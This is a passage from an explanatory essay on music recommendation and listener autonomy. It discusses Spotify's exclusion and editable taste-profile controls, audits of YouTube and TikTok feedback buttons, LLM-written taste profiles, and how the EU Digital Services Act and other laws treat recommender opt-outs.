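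Subscribers could play an album in order or shuffled both before and after the default changed, so on Raz's account the change made little difference to their autonomy. The button was also visible, so it is hard to call either default manipulative. The change mainly helped people who wanted to hear an album in order but kept pressing the large button without thinking. Subscribers who liked to shuffle albums now had to take an extra step, so a default that fits one person's considered preference can hinder another's.

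Adele's argument was about respect for the artist's work, not the listener's autonomy. A listener who plays an album in order lets the artist direct their attention, and one who shuffles it may be exploring it more independently. But Nguyen's view doesn't favour shuffling, because chance is no more the listener's own judgement than Adele's running order is. Someone who plays *30* in order and thinks about why one song follows another is more engaged than someone who shuffles it while doing the dishes.

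### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Someone who argues that autoplay weakens autonomy relies on several claims, and researchers can test only some of them.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| People let autoplay run when they would rather hear something else | Empirical | Asking them at random moments, or switching it off for a random group |
| Years of autoplay make people worse at finding music they like | Empirical | A long randomised trial that ends with everyone choosing unaided |
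| Enjoying a song is not enough if you would not endorse how you came to hear it | Value | Argument about cases such as the promoted station |
| Choosing your own background music is worth the effort | Value | Each listener's own view of what music is for |

Varshney proposes measuring the effect on autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire. It covers how well people's actions fit their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. As with changes in taste, a service would have to run a randomised experiment, perhaps for years, because the questionnaire measures a fairly stable trait. Even if scores clearly dropped, people would still have to decide how much autonomy to give up for convenience.

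## Do controls and laws give listeners more choice?

A listener who wants less rock and more jazz can play more jazz and wait for the recommendations to change. Since 2023 Spotify has also added controls that let people correct its recommendations directly, and some governments now require services to let users switch personalisation off. How much choice these controls and laws add depends on whether the recommendations change as listeners ask and whether the laws apply to music services.

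### What each control changes

In February 2023 Spotify introduced a button that excludes a playlist from a person's taste profile, the description of their taste that Spotify's recommenders share. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), a post by an engineer who worked on the button, explains why. The engineer fell asleep to ambient music, which made up more than 30% of their listening, and their Discover Weekly recommendations filled up with sleepy piano music. Colleagues had the same problem with children's songs, workout music and background music for work.

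The averaging method described in the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose funk lies at (1, 0) and sleep music at (0, 1), and 70% of a person's plays are funk. Their average is (0.7, 0.3). An unheard funk song at (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.92 with that average, but a drowsier song at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.97, so the system ranks it higher. If the person excludes the sleep playlist, the average moves to (1, 0), and the funk song scores 1 while the drowsier song scores 0.8.

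Spotify's button for excluding a playlist from recommendations covers past plays as well as future ones, because a year of nightly white noise would otherwise affect recommendations for months. But a song on the playlist still counts when it is played from elsewhere, such as when a child asks a speaker for it. In 2025 Spotify let people exclude individual tracks too, on both its free and paid tiers. In September 2026 it added a single switch for children's and family music, according to Svetlik's *Now you can stop your kid's taste in music affecting your Spotify* (2026).

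Other controls let people ask for the music they want. Release Radar, Spotify's weekly playlist of new releases, gained personalisation options in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Spotify Release Radar's New Personalization Options Improve Your Music Recommendations*). Prompted Playlist, described earlier, builds only the playlist that a person requests in writing. The editable Taste Profile affects more than one playlist. Spotify announced it in March 2026, tested it in New Zealand, and in September began offering it to paying subscribers aged 18 and over in the United States.

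The Spotify feature shows people a short description of their listening and a box where they can ask to see more or less of something on their home page. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), changes typically appear within a few hours.

| Control | What it affects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a playlist or track | Most recommendations, including search and radio | Recently Played and the home page shortcuts stay the same |
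| Children's and family music switch | Discover Weekly, Daily Mix and the yearly Wrapped summary, among others | Covers one kind of music |
| Editable Taste Profile | The home page | Can't enforce "always show" or "never show" |
| Prompted Playlist | One playlist | Paying subscribers only |

The Taste Profile could help the rock listener in the previous section who wished they could get into jazz, because they can ask for jazz before playing any. But Spotify doesn't say in its announcement how much a note counts against months of rock listening. Requests for less of something may also work less well, since Spotify's research found that written taste profiles handle negation poorly.

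### Does the recommender follow the instruction?

Before launching the exclusion button, Spotify ran a randomised trial in which people who opened any of about 100 playlists, such as Deep Sleep, saw a message about the button. The engineer's post reports that people who used the button later played more recommended music and more music overall, but it doesn't include the size of the increases. The published listening figures are from after the launch. By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the button, and they were playing about 4% more recommended music than before and nearly 10% more music overall.

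These people chose to use the button, so they may have been growing more interested in Spotify anyway. If the two figures describe the same change, someone who played 100 songs a week, 30 of them recommended, would now play 110, about 31 of them recommended. Nearly all the extra songs would be ones they picked themselves, which better recommendations don't obviously explain. Neither figure shows whether people who excluded a sleep playlist got less sleep music.

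In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's control buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded more than half a billion video recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022.

Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that the "dislike" button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, according to Screen Rant, so even the most effective of the three left more than half of unwanted recommendations in place.

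TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reports YouTube's objection that its buttons block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. That is a fair point about what the buttons are for, but a person pressing "not interested" can't easily know it. Rejecting a song is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who rejects a Drake song may be tired of it, dislike Drake, dislike rap or want something quieter at breakfast.

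A recent audit of TikTok, the short-video app, had a more favourable result. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had automated accounts search for a topic, watch 25 of the results and then watch every video on that topic in their feeds. Within 200 videos, cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

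The researchers then copied the cooking account's viewing history onto new accounts so that they all started with the same feed. They paired the accounts and had the two in each pair behave differently.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 400 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched each one, then marked it "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

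Pressing "Not Interested" repeatedly reduced cooking content to about the level seen by an account with no history. In 10 of 15 later runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping, and in the other five the two worked about equally well.

The researchers then had some of the accounts watch their old topic again. Of the accounts that had only skipped it, 11 of 15 got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping, as did 5 of the 15 that had pressed "Not Interested". The true numbers may be higher, because each comparison involved only 200 videos per account and the test was strict. A rise from 10 topic videos to 24 would not have counted as significant.

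It is hard to tell whether the control has failed when a topic returns after someone clicks "Not Interested". A person who goes back to cooking videos may have changed their mind, and a recommender that refused to show any would be ignoring them. But someone trying to give up sports betting might watch a betting video in a weak moment, and the recommender might then give that more weight than their request. In Frankfurt's terms, it would be acting on what they want instead of what they want to want, which they expressed by clicking the button. Kaplan and colleagues found that betting returned in one in five cases after "Not Interested", less often than cooking or fitness.

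The YouTube and TikTok results may differ because the services and years differ, or because Mozilla's volunteers probably pressed the buttons only now and then, whereas the automated accounts marked every video on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues warn that real users may not get the same results. The buttons may therefore work for the few people who keep pressing them. An outside team could run the same test on a music service with accounts that play sleep music every night, half of which exclude it.

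### Who uses controls, and do they feel in control?

By October 2023, 20 million people had used Spotify's exclusion button, about 3.5% of the 574 million monthly users the company reported for that quarter. This doesn't show that the rest were content, because many won't have known about the button, which sits in a menu on each playlist. In Spotify's trial, about 12% of people opened the menu when a message drew attention to the button. TikTok's "Not Interested" option is similarly hard to find, since people have to open the share menu or press and hold the video.

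People adjust settings readily when someone asks them to try a system built around controls. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a trial of a recommender for things to watch, in which participants changed settings 248 times and told the system not to recommend something at least 79 times. Most listeners open a music app to hear music, so they are unlikely to use controls as much.

Some people also don't know what to change. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds solid evidence that control makes people more satisfied, even when it makes recommendations less accurate. But it points out that most controls are designed for people who can already name the change they want. A listener who is vaguely bored with their weekly playlist may not know whether to ask for a new genre, older songs or fewer familiar artists.

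Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a control works. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), researchers showed people a prototype with adjustable feeds and switchable modes. On average, people rated their sense of control at 2.77 for their existing services and 4.51 for the prototype. Because these ratings measure only how people felt, they could have been just as high if the switches had looked convincing but done little.

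*CTRL-Rec* (2025) made a better comparison by testing two working systems. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for logging films, tried a recommender with filters for genre and decade, and another that also accepted requests in plain language. They found the second easier to control and more satisfying, and valued the filters less once they could type requests. The result is encouraging for features such as Prompted Playlist, though the session lasted 30 minutes and was about films. To test whether a control changes what people hear or only makes them feel in control, a service could give one randomly chosen group a working control and another a control with no effect, then compare what people heard and how they felt about it.

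### Taste profiles in words

An editable profile is useful only if people recognise themselves in it. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 Deezer employees in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*. For each person, they took 15 songs by the artists that person had played most, over periods from 30 days to a year. Three language models each wrote a short description of the person's taste from the songs' titles, genres, countries and play counts.

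Participants then rated how well each of 17 descriptions matched their taste, from 1 to 7. Twelve were their own profiles and five were other people's, shown in random order. The researchers subtracted each person's typical rating of a stranger's profile from the ratings they gave their own. Someone who gave their own profile 5 and a stranger's 2 would score 3, while someone who rated generously and gave 7 and 6 would score only 1.

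People generally rated their own profiles higher than strangers'. It made little difference whether a profile covered a month or a year of listening, but the choice of language model did matter. Some groups also got better profiles than others:

- Specialists, whose listening stays within a small area of music, rated their profiles higher than generalists did. Fifteen songs can't cover the taste of someone who listens to 30 genres.
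- Older people, and people who listened to older songs, gave higher ratings.
- Profiles with more rap got lower ratings and those with more metal got higher ones, for all three models. This was still true after the researchers allowed for how much of each genre the person usually played.

The genre results might come from the models, which learn from text that covers some music better than other music, or from poor genre labels in Deezer's data. The sample is also small, and staff at a streaming company are not typical listeners. Models have improved since early 2025, so some of the errors people complained about, such as invented track titles, may be less common now. But a better model still can't describe tastes that are missing from the listening data. One participant loved Brazilian funk carioca and Afrobeat but seldom streamed either, not knowing how to find good tracks, so neither appeared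 in their profile. An editable profile would help this person most, because their plays don't show the interest.

Sguerra and colleagues also tested whether the profiles people liked led to better recommendations. They used each profile to pick out songs the person had played from among 1,000 the person hadn't. Profiles with higher ratings did slightly better for two of the models, but there was no such link for DeepSeek's. The researchers suggest services could write one profile for people to read and another for the recommender to use. That might make the first more pleasant to read, but it would undermine the control, because listeners would be editing a description the recommender doesn't use.

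### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations and, if they offer several ways of ranking, to let people switch between them easily. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and requires them to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance by predicting their preferences. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes the required option as, roughly, a version that isn't personalised.

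No dedicated music service has to offer that option. The European Commission's list of very large platforms, dated 6 November 2026, includes YouTube, with 416.6 million monthly users, but not Spotify, Deezer or Apple Music. Spotify's *Information on monthly active recipients in the EU under the DSA* reports fewer than 45 million users "as defined by the DSA" between August 2023 and February 2024.

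The phrase matters because the Act regulates platforms that spread content posted by their users. Spotify licenses most of its music but also carries podcasts that other people upload and playlists that they make. Spotify (2022) asked lawmakers to clarify how the rules apply to "hybrid platforms" like itself. Counting only the people who use these podcasts and playlists could give a much lower number than counting all users, although Spotify doesn't explain its method in its notice.

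The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's own way of counting users. Zalando, an online fashion shop, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for content from third parties, and the Commission still designated it a very large online platform. The campaign group Access Now objected in *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable* that the second round of designations left out Spotify.

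Spotify publishes transparency reports under Article 15, so it accepts that other parts of the Act apply to it. A European subscriber would therefore notice little beyond published explanations such as Spotify's guide to recommendations. If the Commission did designate Spotify, each of its recommenders would need an option without profiling. Such an option is hard to imagine for some features, since Discover Weekly would be an ordinary playlist if it ignored the listener's history.

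Very large platforms must also have an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had checked recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the choice had an influence, but they didn't say how much. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors confirmed that people could find and change the option. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

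TikTok received the negative conclusion, although the other audits had not clearly shown more. Solarova and colleagues think this pattern may penalise candid auditing. They propose testing platforms with simulated users, much as Kaplan and colleagues did. They also cite research showing that explanations for recommendations can be wrong. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the European rules will bring changes beyond initial compliance.

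### Paid placement and the law

The dispute over Discovery Mode, Spotify's scheme for trading royalties for exposure, also raises a legal question about disclosure. In the United States, federal payola rules require radio and television stations to announce when someone has paid for a song to be played. The rules don't cover streaming services, so the subscriber who sued Spotify had to rely on other law.

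The Digital Services Act requires platforms to label advertisements, which it defines as messages that a platform promotes in return for payment. A court could treat the lower royalty in Spotify's Discovery Mode as a form of payment, or decide that a song isn't an advertisement. In the first case, listeners would see a label next to promoted songs, which Spotify's guide doesn't currently provide for.

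### Rules outside the Digital Services Act

| Rule | What it does | What a listener would notice |
|---|---|---|
| China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022 | Require services to offer an option that doesn't use personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off, and to let people delete the tags used to target them | A switch in the app's settings |
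| Canada's Online Streaming Act, 2023 | Lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on how services showcase Canadian music, but not require a particular algorithm | Possibly more prominent Canadian music, depending on the conditions |
| Quebec's Bill 109, passed in 2025 | Lets the government set requirements for how much French-language content services offer and how easily people can find it | Possibly more French-language music on the home page, once regulations set the amounts |
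| The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act | Would address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation | Nothing yet |

China's rule is the closest to the right that European music listeners lack. It applies to services of any size, so it covers music apps too. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year. If the final law restricted autoplay as an addictive feature, it might be switched off by default.

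The Canadian and Quebec rules are instead meant to make sure that local and French-language music reaches people, and listeners don't decide how much of it they are offered. The rules could still widen listeners' choice in Raz's sense, because someone in Montreal who hears only American hits may never learn the names of local artists to search for.

Promotion alone may not keep songs prominent, though. YouTube Music's boost for new releases faded within days, once the model learned that people weren't clicking on many of them. A rule that pushed French-language songs to people regardless of taste could lead them to skip those songs, and the skips would then count against the songs in later recommendations. A service would do better to find the French-language songs that suit each listener, which takes more personalisation.

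### What is left without personalisation?

Critics of opt-out rights say a feed without personal data may just be a popularity chart. TikTok's version supports this objection. When the company introduced the option in Europe in 2023, it said people would see popular videos from their area and around the world. Since 2023, YouTube has shown almost no recommendations on the home page to people who turn off their watch history and have little earlier history. They can still search and open their subscriptions.

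A chart would probably serve listeners worse on average than personalised recommendations. In Schnidman's model of Spotify, recommending songs purely by popularity served listeners worse than personalised recommendations did, and worse even than random ones. The evidence is more mixed on how varied each person's listening would be. In the Spotify podcast trial, listeners who saw a list of popular shows heard a wider range of categories than those who saw personalised suggestions. That list was based on people's age, gender and country, so it too might count as profiling under European law.

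A service could offer better alternatives, such as songs chosen by editors or a home page that lists new releases by date. Radio could start from the song a person has just picked and choose others only by their similarity, without using the person's listening history. Written requests might work best. A request such as "Brazilian funk from the 1970s, nothing famous" contains most of the information a recommender needs, although Spotify's Prompted Playlist currently combines such requests with the person's full listening history.

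Article 38 requires only one option without profiling and sets no standard for its quality. A service that earns more from personalised listening has little reason to make the alternative good. If the alternative is a dull chart and people switch back, the company can present this as proof that they prefer personalisation, though it shows only that they prefer it to the chart.
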